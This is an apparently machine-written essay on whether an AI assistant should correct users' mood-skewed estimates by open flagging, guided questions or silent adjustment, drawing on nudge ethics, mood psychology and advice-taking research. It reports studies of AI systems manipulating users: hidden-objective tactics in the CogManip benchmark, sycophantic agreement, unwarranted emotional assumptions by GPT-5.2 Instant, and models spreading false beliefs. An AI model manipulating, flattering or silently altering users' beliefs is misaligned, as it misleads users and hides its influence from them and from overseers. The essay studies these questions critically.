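Suppose the assistant has asked how the search is going and learned that the accountant has two interviews next week. It now has good reason to put the chance of a year without work nearer 40% than 90%, and at 40%, cashing out the pension costs more than it saves. The assistant could explain this, or it could get the accountant to leave the pension alone by other means, some of which would be manipulative even though 40% is the better estimate.

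### Nudges and the tests for them

In a 2008 book, Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularized nudges, which predictably steer people through how options or facts are presented, without removing any option. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) discusses two standard examples. A school cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, where students are more likely to pick it. A company asks employees to commit next year's raise to their pensions, because people give up money more easily before they receive it. An assistant nudges the accountant if it mentions the tax on early withdrawals first, or describes leaving a pension alone as the usual choice.

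Thaler and Sunstein would allow officials to use only nudges they could defend openly, the same condition Jolls and Sunstein set for debiasing. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls. A developer could easily defend a policy of always mentioning tax first, but would have more trouble defending one of quoting cheerful statistics to people who sound sad.

Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that passing this test doesn't make a nudge acceptable. In an example from Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), a cinema chain announces that its previews will contain subliminal advertisements, and audiences could still fairly object.

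Bovens says that many nudges "work better in the dark". For example, students who know why the salad comes first may reach past it. He thinks a watchful person should be able to detect each nudge as it happens, so a general announcement isn't enough. The accountant could detect a one-sided choice of statistics by looking up the survey, but would have nothing to look up if the adjustment were silent.

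Saghai (2013) argues that an influence preserves freedom of choice if it leaves every option open and doesn't control the person, meaning that they can easily resist it. To resist, people need to be able to notice that something is pulling them away from their own goals, and then hold back. A tired accountant at midnight may be less able than usual to do either.

Resisting a nudge doesn't always require noticing it, though. De Marco and Douglas separate the two tests in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, and elsewhere they illustrate the point with a diner called Liliana. She is tempted by a chocolate pudding, thinks about her diet and takes only the salad, never suspecting that someone arranged the display to tempt her. The accountant could likewise ignore "leave the pension alone" without suspecting that the assistant had adjusted anything. So silent adjustment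 may pass Saghai's test even though it fails Bovens's.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a more basic objection in 2010, which Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They understand autonomy as control over one's own evaluations and deliberation, and they think any influence other than rational persuasion can reduce it. They suggest that if subliminal messages worked, using them to make people brush their teeth might threaten liberty more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because the drivers at least know what is going on. But they see little wrong with measures that offset a weakness without pushing people towards one option, such as a cooling-off period. By that standard, the assistant may suggest that the accountant wait until morning to decide.

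The philosopher Neil Levy replies that many nudges do give people reasons. When an employer enrolls everyone in a pension plan by default, employees can reasonably take this as a recommendation. Those who stay enrolled are responding to evidence that someone better informed thinks enrolling is wise. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine similarly argues that nudging need not be manipulative or disrespectful, and that its critics and defenders share a mistaken view of the mind.

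Levy's reply works only if the order in which the assistant presents information is an accurate signal. The accountant can learn something true from hearing about tax first if the assistant put it first because it matters most. But if the assistant does this only for users who sound sad, the accountant will assume that the order reflects the pension rules, when it reflects the accountant's own tone.

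### Two accounts of manipulation

These tests apply to nudges, but an assistant can also manipulate someone by other means. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. For Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to move them away from these standards, as the influencer understands them.

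In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is afraid that her employer will lay people off. Her partner Jack reminds her of this while they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. Jack doesn't lie, but he deliberately makes her think about something he knows is irrelevant to which family they should visit.

Manipulation resembles lying because it is judged by the influencer's own standards. Just as people who sincerely say something false are not lying, people who sincerely try to improve someone's beliefs are not manipulating them, even if they are mistaken. Noggle allows that they may do this without giving arguments, and calls it "non-rational counselling". They can still be pushy or cruel, but those are separate faults.

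Under Sunstein's definition, an attempt to influence a choice is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Good intentions and good results don't change whether an attempt is manipulative, though good results may justify it. A salesperson who manipulates someone into buying a car has still manipulated them even if they come to love the car.

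The word "sufficiently" leaves room for judgment. A friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice isn't manipulating anyone. In one of Sunstein's borderline cases, officials warn people that neglecting some precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He considers this mildly manipulative but possibly justified if it saves enough lives.

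Barnhill (2016) questions whether a lack of reflection defines manipulation. Sunstein credits Barnhill with the point that some responses, such as an immediate attraction to a person, properly involve no deliberation but may still be open to manipulation. The founder's joy at signing a customer is one such response. An assistant that adopted a gloomy tone to spoil that joy might be manipulating the founder even if it did not affect the founder's reasoning.

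Applied to the five possible replies, the two accounts give these results:

| Reply | Noggle's account | Sunstein's account | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the 90% as given | Manipulative if the assistant thinks 90% is badly wrong and deliberately withholds relevant facts | Usually not manipulative, because the assistant isn't trying to change the choice | Deliberate silence |
| Evidence-only answer | Not manipulative if the assistant gives the figures it considers most relevant | Not manipulative if it presents them plainly | Slanted wording that the assistant sincerely thinks will improve accuracy |
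| Guided re-estimation | Not manipulative if sincere, even if the questions are leading | Not manipulative if the questions are open | Leading questions |
| Flagging | Not manipulative if the assistant believes mood is relevant | Not manipulative if it invites the user to reflect | Little, if the remark is sincere and calm |
| Silent adjustment | Not manipulative if it aims at accuracy, unless the hidden change is itself a relevant fact | Manipulative, because the user can't reflect on a change they don't know about | Whether a good aim is enough |

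Flagging can count as manipulation under both accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of common manipulative tactics includes making people doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's. An assistant could have this effect if it told the accountant every night that sadness was distorting their view and then supplied its own estimate. Under Noggle's account, this would be manipulation only if the assistant thought the accountant's judgment was sound.

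The entry for silent adjustment under Noggle's account is the hardest to settle. Noggle counts deliberate omission as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations go to salaries and other overhead. The assistant's disagreement with the 90% is highly relevant because the pension decision depends on whether the chance is above 50%. A defender of silent adjustment could say that the accountant needs a good plan and not a history of how the assistant arrived at it, but if the assistant hides the disagreement knowing it is relevant, it is probably manipulating the accountant on Noggle's account too.

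### Choosing between true statistics

An assistant can also influence the accountant by how it words a single figure. Suppose that a year after losing their jobs, 75% of comparable accountants have found work and 25% have not. Both figures describe the same facts, but people may react to them differently. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive than if the surgeon says that 10% die.

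Part of the difference may be reasonable. In experiments the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson published in 2003, people were more likely to describe a treatment by its survival rate when that rate was high compared with the alternative. A listener who hears "75% have found work" can therefore infer that the speaker thinks 75% is good. This supports Levy's view that frames carry information. So an assistant that chooses a frame to cheer someone up gives false information about its own opinion.

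Defenders of nudging often point out that the surgeon has to use one wording or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a job candidate on a crowded subway car, who can't avoid bumping into people but still shouldn't bump a rival out of the door on purpose. Koralus also doubts that framing effects are as common as popular books suggest, and cites an analysis by Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and colleagues (2022) that found no remaining evidence for nudging after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If Koralus is right, the choice between 25% and 75% may matter less than critics fear.

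A sensible rule is to begin with the outcome the user estimated. The accountant estimated the chance of being out of work, so "25%" can be compared directly with "90%". The founder estimated the chance of success and should hear how many similar companies succeed. Because this rule gives the accountant the gloomier wording and the founder the rosier one, the assistant should also state the opposite outcome. It could tell the accountant, "Of 100 accountants like you, 25 are still out of work and 75 have found jobs." One number still has to come first, but the choice depends on the user's question rather than their mood.

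The two wordings also aren't always equivalent. In the re-employment survey, about 65% of people were working again, but it would be false to say that 35% couldn't find work, because some of the others had stopped looking.

In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) points out that anyone who uses framing to correct a flawed choice needs a standard for the correct one. Thaler and Sunstein use people's own "purified" preferences as that standard, but behavioral economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. An advisor can use calibration to judge the accountant's probability estimate, but not to decide how much the accountant should dread a year without work.

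### Silent adjustment

The best argument for silent adjustment is that forecasters routinely do something similar. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, combined its members' probabilities and then pushed the result further from 50%, because averages tend to be too cautious. Weather services correct their computer models for known errors before they publish a forecast. British Treasury guidance has told officials to raise their cost estimates to allow for optimism, by up to 44% for standard civil engineering projects.

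None of them asks the original forecaster for permission each time. Users presumably also want accurate advice more than they want to know how the assistant treated their figures. The accountant gets a sound plan without being told that they sound sad.

But someone who joins a forecasting team submits a probability to be combined with others, and the resulting forecast belongs to the team, which has published its method. The accountant's 90% is a belief about their own life, and it will affect other decisions after the conversation ends. An assistant that says "plan for four or five months without pay" has corrected its advice about the pension but not the accountant's belief. The accountant may then turn down a training course or sell the car because nobody has told them that 90% looks too high.

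The accountant also can't contest a hidden correction. Suppose they felt 90% sure of a year without work, recognized they were having a bad night, and told the assistant 80% instead. If the assistant silently makes the same allowance for mood (0.8 in log-odds), it arrives at 64%, having corrected for the same sadness twice. If it had mentioned the allowance, the accountant could have replied, "I've already taken that into account." The Treasury's guidance is public, so an engineer who has already budgeted for overruns can say so.

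Openness also has a drawback, because users may talk the assistant out of corrections that were right. With the earlier detector, an assistant that silently adjusted all 170 flagged estimates would make 80 justified adjustments and 90 mistaken ones. Suppose instead that it tells the users, and that 60 of the 90 wrongly flagged users and 20 of the 80 correctly flagged users persuade it to drop the adjustment. It then makes 60 justified adjustments and 30 mistaken ones. These numbers are invented, and the gain depends on users being more likely to reject wrong corrections than right ones. If they objected at random, openness would not improve the proportion of justified adjustments.

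People who discover silent adjustments also start to undo them. Someone whose partner always says dinner is at seven when it is at seven thirty soon learns to turn up late. An accountant who suspected the assistant of softening its answers might hear "four or five months" and think "probably nine". Such users would distrust the assistant even when it had adjusted nothing.

Thaler and Sunstein themselves worried about hidden influence because it is "impossible to monitor", according to *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*. The paper defines a non-transparent nudge as one whose targets can't work out who designed it, what it is for or how it works. The accountant may know who built the assistant but can't tell that it has changed anything, let alone why. Researchers outside the company would also struggle to tell a well-meant adjustment from a self-serving one, since both would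 look like ordinary advice.

### Consent in advance

A developer might answer these objections by adding a setting, off by default, labeled "Allow for my mood when I estimate chances". Sunstein thinks that individual consent can justify manipulation. In one of his examples, an alcoholic who is trying to quit asks his wife to use any technique and tells her, "Manipulation is very much on the table." Similarly, the accountant might turn on the setting during a calm week, knowing how the future looks to them on bad nights.

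This largely answers the complaint about disrespect, provided the consent is real. Someone who accepts forty pages of terms hasn't agreed to have their estimates changed, nor has someone who never noticed that the setting was on. People often leave defaults unchanged out of inertia, so a developer that turned the setting on for everyone would learn little about what users wanted. Users would also need to know whether it applies to good moods. The founder might agree to an assistant that raises gloomy estimates, then be dismayed when it lowers the 95%.

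Consent doesn't fully solve the problem of contesting corrections, and it doesn't make them more accurate. In Bovens's terms, the accountant would know that the assistant makes adjustments in general but couldn't detect this one. They therefore couldn't tell the assistant that it had mistaken tiredness for sadness, or that they had already lowered the figure themselves.

The developer could fix most of this by showing the change with a note such as "I've used 80% here where you said 90%, because you asked me to allow for low moods. Tap to undo." Only people who have asked not to see such notes, perhaps because they find them upsetting, would lose anything. For them, the assistant could keep a record to read later. An adult can reasonably choose that arrangement, but this narrow exception doesn't justify silent adjustment for everyone else.

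### What AI adds

Friends have always softened bad news, usually with little harm. A friend who misjudges the accountant affects one person, but an assistant with the same habit could mislead everyone who writes to it in a similar tone. Koralus worries that nudging on this scale would interfere with how people learn from each other's different judgments. If thousands of laid-off workers all planned for four or five months because one model had softened its answers, they would have fewer independent opinions to check the plan against.

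An assistant may also remember a lot about the user. Xu and colleagues call it "stealth influence" when a system shapes people's decisions without their knowledge. They recommend that an assistant discard any judgment about a user's vulnerability once the situation that prompted it has passed. For example, an assistant that noted in March that the accountant was a pessimist shouldn't still be discounting their estimates in September.

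Hidden influence is more worrying when the company behind an assistant may profit from one answer. Sunstein describes how American banks, after a new rule required customers to opt in to costly overdraft programs, urged them to "STAY PROTECTED". A broker's assistant could likewise leave the founder's elation unchecked because an excited customer invests more. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein names AI, algorithms and social media as sources of a "particular capacity to manipulate people", including into giving up their time and money.

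A system trained to keep people talking could find manipulative ways of doing so by trial and error, even if no one at the company intended it. Philosophers disagree about whether influence without intent is manipulation, and Noggle's account would be hard to apply here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators are negligent in that they don't care whether their methods show people good reasons. That would fit a developer that measured how long users stayed but never checked why they stayed.

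Chatbots can change people's minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true. The study suggests that specific evidence can shift even firmly held beliefs, which is encouraging for an assistant correcting the accountant openly.

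Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to persuade made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point, much less than many people had feared. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would shift opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its factual claims would be wrong, compared with 16% for the average model setup they tested.

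An AI can therefore be persuasive without being accurate. In a 2026 follow-up, Costello and other colleagues found that GPT-4o could increase belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it could reduce it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to spread false beliefs. These experiments measured opinions about politics and conspiracies, and people may be harder to persuade about their own job prospects, which they know more about. Persuasion may also fail to change behavior. Participants in a study by Maier and colleagues found a chatbot convincing but did not donate more to charity.

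Manipulation is harder to measure when the model hasn't been told to persuade anyone. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios. In each scenario, the model had an objective that the user couldn't see. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, for a possible total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower although it was about as capable, which suggests that capable models don't have to be manipulative.

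Life planning, the category closest to the accountant's question, was one of the three riskiest, with an average above 26.5 points. The models never flatly denied established facts. They relied more on sycophantic feedback and subtler tactics, such as concealing their aims. Rules against false statements would not cover some of these tactics.

The scores are only a rough guide to what would happen to a person. The simulated users gave up more of their independence when the manipulation score was higher, with a correlation of −0.89 between the score and their resistance, but GPT-4o produced both the users' behavior and the ratings. Yue and colleagues also had people rate 1,680 of the conversations. They found that changing DeepSeek-V3.2's hidden instructions, in either a harmful or a benign direction, strongly affected its tactics. The accountant can't read those instructions, so they can't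 tell whether the assistant's pension advice serves them or the company that wrote the instructions.

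## What happens when people are told that mood may be shaping their estimate?

An assistant that tells the accountant that a low mood may have affected the 90% estimate is at least influencing the accountant openly, but this doesn't guarantee a better estimate. The accountant may ignore the remark, resent it or adjust too far. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem since the early 1980s.

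### Blaming the weather

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, reports the best-known experiments. In one, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. When nobody mentioned the weather, people rated their satisfaction at about 4.9 out of 10 on average on rainy days, compared with 6.6 on sunny days. In other calls, the interviewer pretended to be calling from another city and first asked about the weather. The rainy-day average was then 6.7, almost the same as on sunny days. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people had treated their low mood as evidence about their lives, and stopped doing so once they saw that the weather might have caused it.

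Their other experiment suggests that a false explanation can work just as well. They had 61 students describe a recent happy or sad event in a soundproof room. Students who described a sad event rated their lives lower, unless the researchers had told them that the room might make them tense. The bad feeling came mostly from the memory, but the students who had been warned about the room stopped treating it as evidence. If an assistant attributes the accountant's gloom to tiredness when it comes from forty unanswered applications, the accountant may likewise dismiss a feeling that reflected real evidence.

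People in good moods didn't respond to either kind of explanation. Schwarz and Clore suggested that people look for the causes of unpleasant feelings more than the causes of pleasant ones. So telling the founder "you sound thrilled tonight" might do little to change their 95% estimate.

The telephone experiment had only about 14 people in each of its six conditions. Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect that the interviewer's question was supposed to remove. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction in data on more than a million Americans. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests of whether mood affects such ratings and mostly found small effects or none. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*, a handbook chapter, also describes the effects as generally small.

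Researchers disagree about whether weather affects how people rate their lives. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, followed the same people over time and found that day-to-day changes in weather did affect their ratings. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the existing data are overwhelmingly against a weather effect, but this doesn't refute the theory that people use their moods as information. The blog also reports Schwarz's objection that the 1983 study was about misattribution (crediting a feeling to the wrong cause), not weather. That fairly describes the study's purpose, but if rain barely changes how people rate their lives, the interviewer's question had little to correct, and chance may explain much of the striking result.

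Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté (2013) studied decisions instead of life satisfaction. In their experiments, anxiety about something unrelated made people take fewer risks, mainly if they were poor at working out what causes emotions. Telling participants where their anxiety came from removed the difference between these people and the rest. A remark about mood may therefore help most when the user would not have made the connection alone.

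Yip and Côté had caused the anxiety themselves, so they knew it was irrelevant to the decision. An assistant rarely has that information about a user's mood. Yip and Côté also measured how much risk people took, which doesn't show whether anyone judged the odds more accurately.

### Adjusting too far

Even when the remark is correct, the user still has to decide how much to change the estimate. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that people can remove a bias only if they know they have it, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust. An accountant who is asked "Could the 90% be partly that?" learns that there may be a bias and gets a hint of its direction, but has no idea of its size. The accountant has to guess, and might lower the estimate from 90% to 40% to remove an effect of 9 points.

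People who try to correct for a bias can overcorrect and reverse it. Leonard Berkowitz and Bartholomeu Troccoli (1990) made some people physically uncomfortable and had them judge a stranger. Discomfort led to harsher judgments when people were distracted from their feelings, but to kinder ones when they paid attention to how they felt.

Wrong flags make the problem worse. The detector described earlier flagged 170 users, of whom only 80 had mood-driven estimates. Suppose that mood had raised each of those 80 estimates by 9 points and left the other 90 alone. The table shows how far the 170 estimates would be, on average, from what the same people would have said in a neutral mood:

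| How flagged users respond | Average distance from neutral-mood estimate |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 4.2 points |
| Everyone takes off 9 points | 4.8 points |
| Everyone takes off 15 points | 10.8 points |
| 60 of the 90 wrongly flagged users and 20 of the other 80 ignore the remark, and the rest take off 9 points | 2.6 points |

Even an adjustment of exactly the right size does slightly more harm than good if everyone makes it, because most of the flags are wrong. Flagging helps in this example only when users can tell a mistaken flag from a sound one, but the mood that prompts the flag may also affect how they judge it.

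### Mood and the use of advice

Psychologists often measure how much people use advice by how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the accountant starts at 90%, hears 35% and ends at 68%, they have moved 22 of a possible 55 points, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.4. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it completely.

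Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer (2008) made people feel grateful, angry or neutral, asked them to make estimates, and then gave them another person's estimate as advice. Grateful people moved further towards the advice than neutral people did, and angry people moved less far, although neither emotion had anything to do with the adviser. Because the advice was good, the grateful people's final estimates were more accurate and the angry people's were less accurate.

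Anxiety works differently from anger. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) found in eight experiments that anxious people sought and took more advice, apparently because anxiety lowered their confidence. But they were worse at telling good advice from bad, and failed to discount advice from people with a conflict of interest.

An accountant who is furious about the layoff might therefore dismiss a good survey, while an anxious one might accept a mistaken remark about their mood. This is a problem for flagging mood, because the users most likely to be persuaded by the remark may be the least able to reject it when it is wrong. A high weight of advice also doesn't by itself show that flagging succeeded.

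The founder may be easier to advise than expected. *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others* (2026) cites research in which people who felt happy or grateful took more advice. But taking a stranger's estimate on a neutral question is easier than accepting bad news about one's own company.

Most of this research used human advisers. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, notes that people may consider humans better at judging emotions and AI better at technical or mathematical tasks. If so, the accountant may take the assistant's re-employment figures more seriously than its opinion of their mood.

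### Relying on the assistant too much

People can also accept a machine's suggestion because it came from a machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably.

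That finding implies that users may be especially slow to reject a wrong remark about mood. The accountant can check a re-employment rate by opening the survey, but checking whether sadness has shifted an estimate means imagining how the job market would look on a better day, which is hard to do at midnight and may not give a clear answer.

Bengio and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in their text and the opinions they held towards its suggestions. They also report that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. If an assistant guessed the accountant's mood correctly on the first night, the accountant might therefore trust its next few guesses too much.

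Making people think slowly before they accept a suggestion can reduce the influence of the first answer they see. The assistant could ask what figure the accountant would have given last weekend, and why, before suggesting that tonight's is too high. Bengio and colleagues warn that such measures work better in some settings than in others, and that people often use AI to avoid this kind of effort. An accountant who wants a quick answer about a pension may not put up with the extra question.

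### "Stop. Take a breath."

In early 2026, some ChatGPT users objected when the assistant commented on feelings they hadn't mentioned. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, then widely used in ChatGPT, often tried to calm people down. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, users complained on Reddit that the model made them feel "infantilized" by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information. One said that telling people to calm down has never calmed anyone. Some canceled their subscriptions.

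OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a replacement model on March 3 and admitted that the older one could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring the user that they weren't broken, which OpenAI called unnecessary and unhelpful. GPT-5.3 Instant went more directly to the city's dating scene, but it still offered reassurance further down, in less personal terms. It said that the problem was not usually that something was wrong with the person, and later that the user might not be to blame.

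The complaints show that some people strongly dislike this kind of remark, but not how many, because users who found the tone comforting had less reason to post about it. GPT-5.2 Instant's stock phrases also differ from careful flagging. Asking the accountant "could the low mood be part of why it looks like 90%?" gives a reason to reconsider that estimate, whereas "Take a breath" is only an instruction to calm down.

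Still, users could easily hear both as condescending, especially if they weren't upset.

### Recommendations and open choices

People who dislike being told how they feel may not want an adviser to leave every decision to them. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) compared two kinds of expert in six experiments with 3,867 participants. Both explained the options and said that neither was objectively better. One then recommended an option, while the other told people to follow their own preferences. Kassirer and colleagues call the recommendation paternalistic, although it left people free to choose and was much milder than what philosophers usually mean by the word.

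Participants generally preferred experts who made a recommendation. In a scenario about choosing a retirement plan, they rated the helpfulness of an adviser who recommended a plan at 5.04 out of 7, compared with 3.87 for one who left the decision to them. They also considered the adviser who made a recommendation more competent. When people compared two doctors side by side, 67.5% chose the one who gave a recommendation. The preference held even when the patient in the scenario hadn't asked what to do.

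In a pilot study of 127 physicians, about half wrongly expected patients to find them more helpful if they kept their opinion to themselves.

Explaining more narrowed the gap. In one experiment, some advisers also walked people through similar cases and described what past clients or patients had chosen. Average ratings of helpfulness, from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| | Adviser leaves the decision to the person | Adviser makes a recommendation |
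|---|---|---|
| No extra guidance | 4.31 | 5.07 |
| Extra guidance | 5.25 | 5.63 |

An adviser who gave guidance but no recommendation scored slightly higher than one who gave a recommendation but no guidance. This suggests that an assistant using guided re-estimation can talk the accountant through what happened to similar people and let the accountant choose the final figure without seeming unhelpful.

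In their last experiment, Kassirer and colleagues used real raffles instead of imagined decisions and found no overall preference for recommendations. Participants favored recommendations only when they found the choice difficult, and sometimes preferred to decide without one when it was easy. The accountant is probably torn about the pension, but the founder, with an estimate of 95%, may find the investment decision easy and so have little use for a recommendation.

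The results give an assistant a reason to make a recommendation when it has grounds to, such as "I'd leave the pension alone for now", instead of only listing considerations. But the advisers never disputed anyone's beliefs or mentioned their emotions, so the results don't show that people would welcome being told "your mood is misleading you". The ratings also don't show that the recommendations led to better decisions.

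### Trust in an adviser who disagrees

People may trust an adviser less when its advice counteracts their bias. Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, in *Effective but untrustworthy* (2025), showed 512 people in Japan images made of dark and light tiles, which stood for a patient's cells. Participants said whether more than half of each image was dark, and most tended to overestimate the dark area. They judged one set of images alone, a second with advice from a supposed AI system, and a third alone again.

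The system called an image mostly dark when the dark area passed a threshold, which the researchers varied between groups. A threshold of 50% made the system accurate. A threshold of 55% made it underestimate the dark area, the opposite of most participants' bias, and a threshold of 45% gave it the same bias as most participants.

On the hardest images, participants advised by the accurate system were right 75.7% of the time. Those whose system moderately shared the usual bias were right only 61.5% of the time, while those whose system was moderately biased in the opposite direction did almost as well as the accurate group, at 73.8%. But within the groups that saw a biased system, people tended to trust it more when their own errors had run in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 in strength. These correlations don't prove that disagreement caused the distrust, and judging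 tiles is very different from forecasting one's own career.

An assistant that exaggerates to offset a user's bias misstates its own opinion, and Shirasuna and colleagues found that exaggeration brought no gain in accuracy over honest advice while people were using the system. Exaggeration also can't always offset the bias fully. If the accountant moves only halfway from 90% towards any figure the assistant gives, an honest estimate of 40% would bring them to 65%. To bring them to 40%, the assistant would have to say −10%, which isn't a possible probability.

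People also like advisers who take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering agreement became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

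Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels, in which people want to feel justified. The accountant may welcome disagreement more than people in a quarrel do, because learning that 90% is too high would presumably be a relief. The founder is more like Cheng's participants, because agreement means that a cherished plan is sound.

### Ratings of real conversations

Evidence from actual use agrees with Cheng's experiments. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Because they couldn't see what happened afterwards, they mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and in a test, more than 95% of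 its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare, as Anthropic's summary of the research sets out. Mild ones were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, so the researchers also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations:

| Potential harm | Conversations with severe potential | Ratings when potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when the harm seemed to have occurred |
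|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Replaced values | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Some people who sent a message that Claude drafted came back to say they regretted it, which explains some of the low ratings. But those who adopted a false belief usually didn't realize anything was wrong. A founder whose assistant confirmed the 95% might similarly rate the answer highly and invest the savings the next morning.

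When beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement. The second most common was false precision, in which the assistant gave unjustified detail about things nobody could know, including predictions about the future. An assistant that replaced the accountant's 90% with "31.4%" would be giving false precision while trying to avoid sycophancy.

Conversations with users in distressing circumstances carried a higher risk, which rose with the severity of the distress. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Risk also varied by subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with about 1% of those about business and finance. The accountant's question belongs to one of the safer categories, but it would also count as coming from someone in the middle of a major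 life disruption.

The ratings are imperfect evidence because only some users leave them and each one covers a whole conversation. Someone may have liked the pension advice and not noticed the flattery. Even so, a developer that judged flagging by thumbs up could easily reject a remark that improved people's estimates in favor of one that only pleased them.

Training can pass such preferences on to a model. Developers often train assistants using a preference model, which predicts which replies people would choose. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit these harms from an assistant. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not increase the rate of harmful replies much, so the preference model was less biased than the raw ratings, but selecting them did not reduce the rate either.

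### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the accountant's case directly, by having an assistant tell people that mood may be affecting their forecasts about their own lives and then scoring those forecasts. Schwarz and Clore drew people's attention to the source of their mood, but asked them to rate their life satisfaction, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Mueller and colleagues compared job seekers' expectations with what happened to them, but did not try to change those expectations. Therapy researchers have measured whether patients feel better, and studies of chatbots have mostly measured belief, trust or liking.

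To find out, researchers could ask job seekers how they feel and how likely they are to get an interview within a month, then randomly assign them to receive base rates, a remark about mood, both or neither. Everyone would then give a second estimate. Comparing the group that got both with the group that got only base rates would test the main argument for flagging mood, that it helps people who accept the average but feel sure they are the exception.

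The study would have to be large, because mood's average effect is modest and individual outcomes depend heavily on luck. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of getting no interview, low mood has raised the average estimate to 39%, and estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a remark about mood led everyone to lower their estimate by exactly 9 points, the average Brier score would improve by only 0.0081, the square of 0.09. By the usual statistical standards, researchers comparing only final scores would need about 14,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they scored each person's first and second estimates against the same outcome, they would need about 1,000 per group. Real users would adjust by different amounts, so both designs would need more people.

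The researchers would also need to include sad people whose forecasts were right and people in a neutral mood, as in a fair test of guided re-estimation. Elated people would be harder to study, because a founder's forecast of success may take years to score. The researchers could instead ask founders how many new customers they expect to sign by the end of the quarter.
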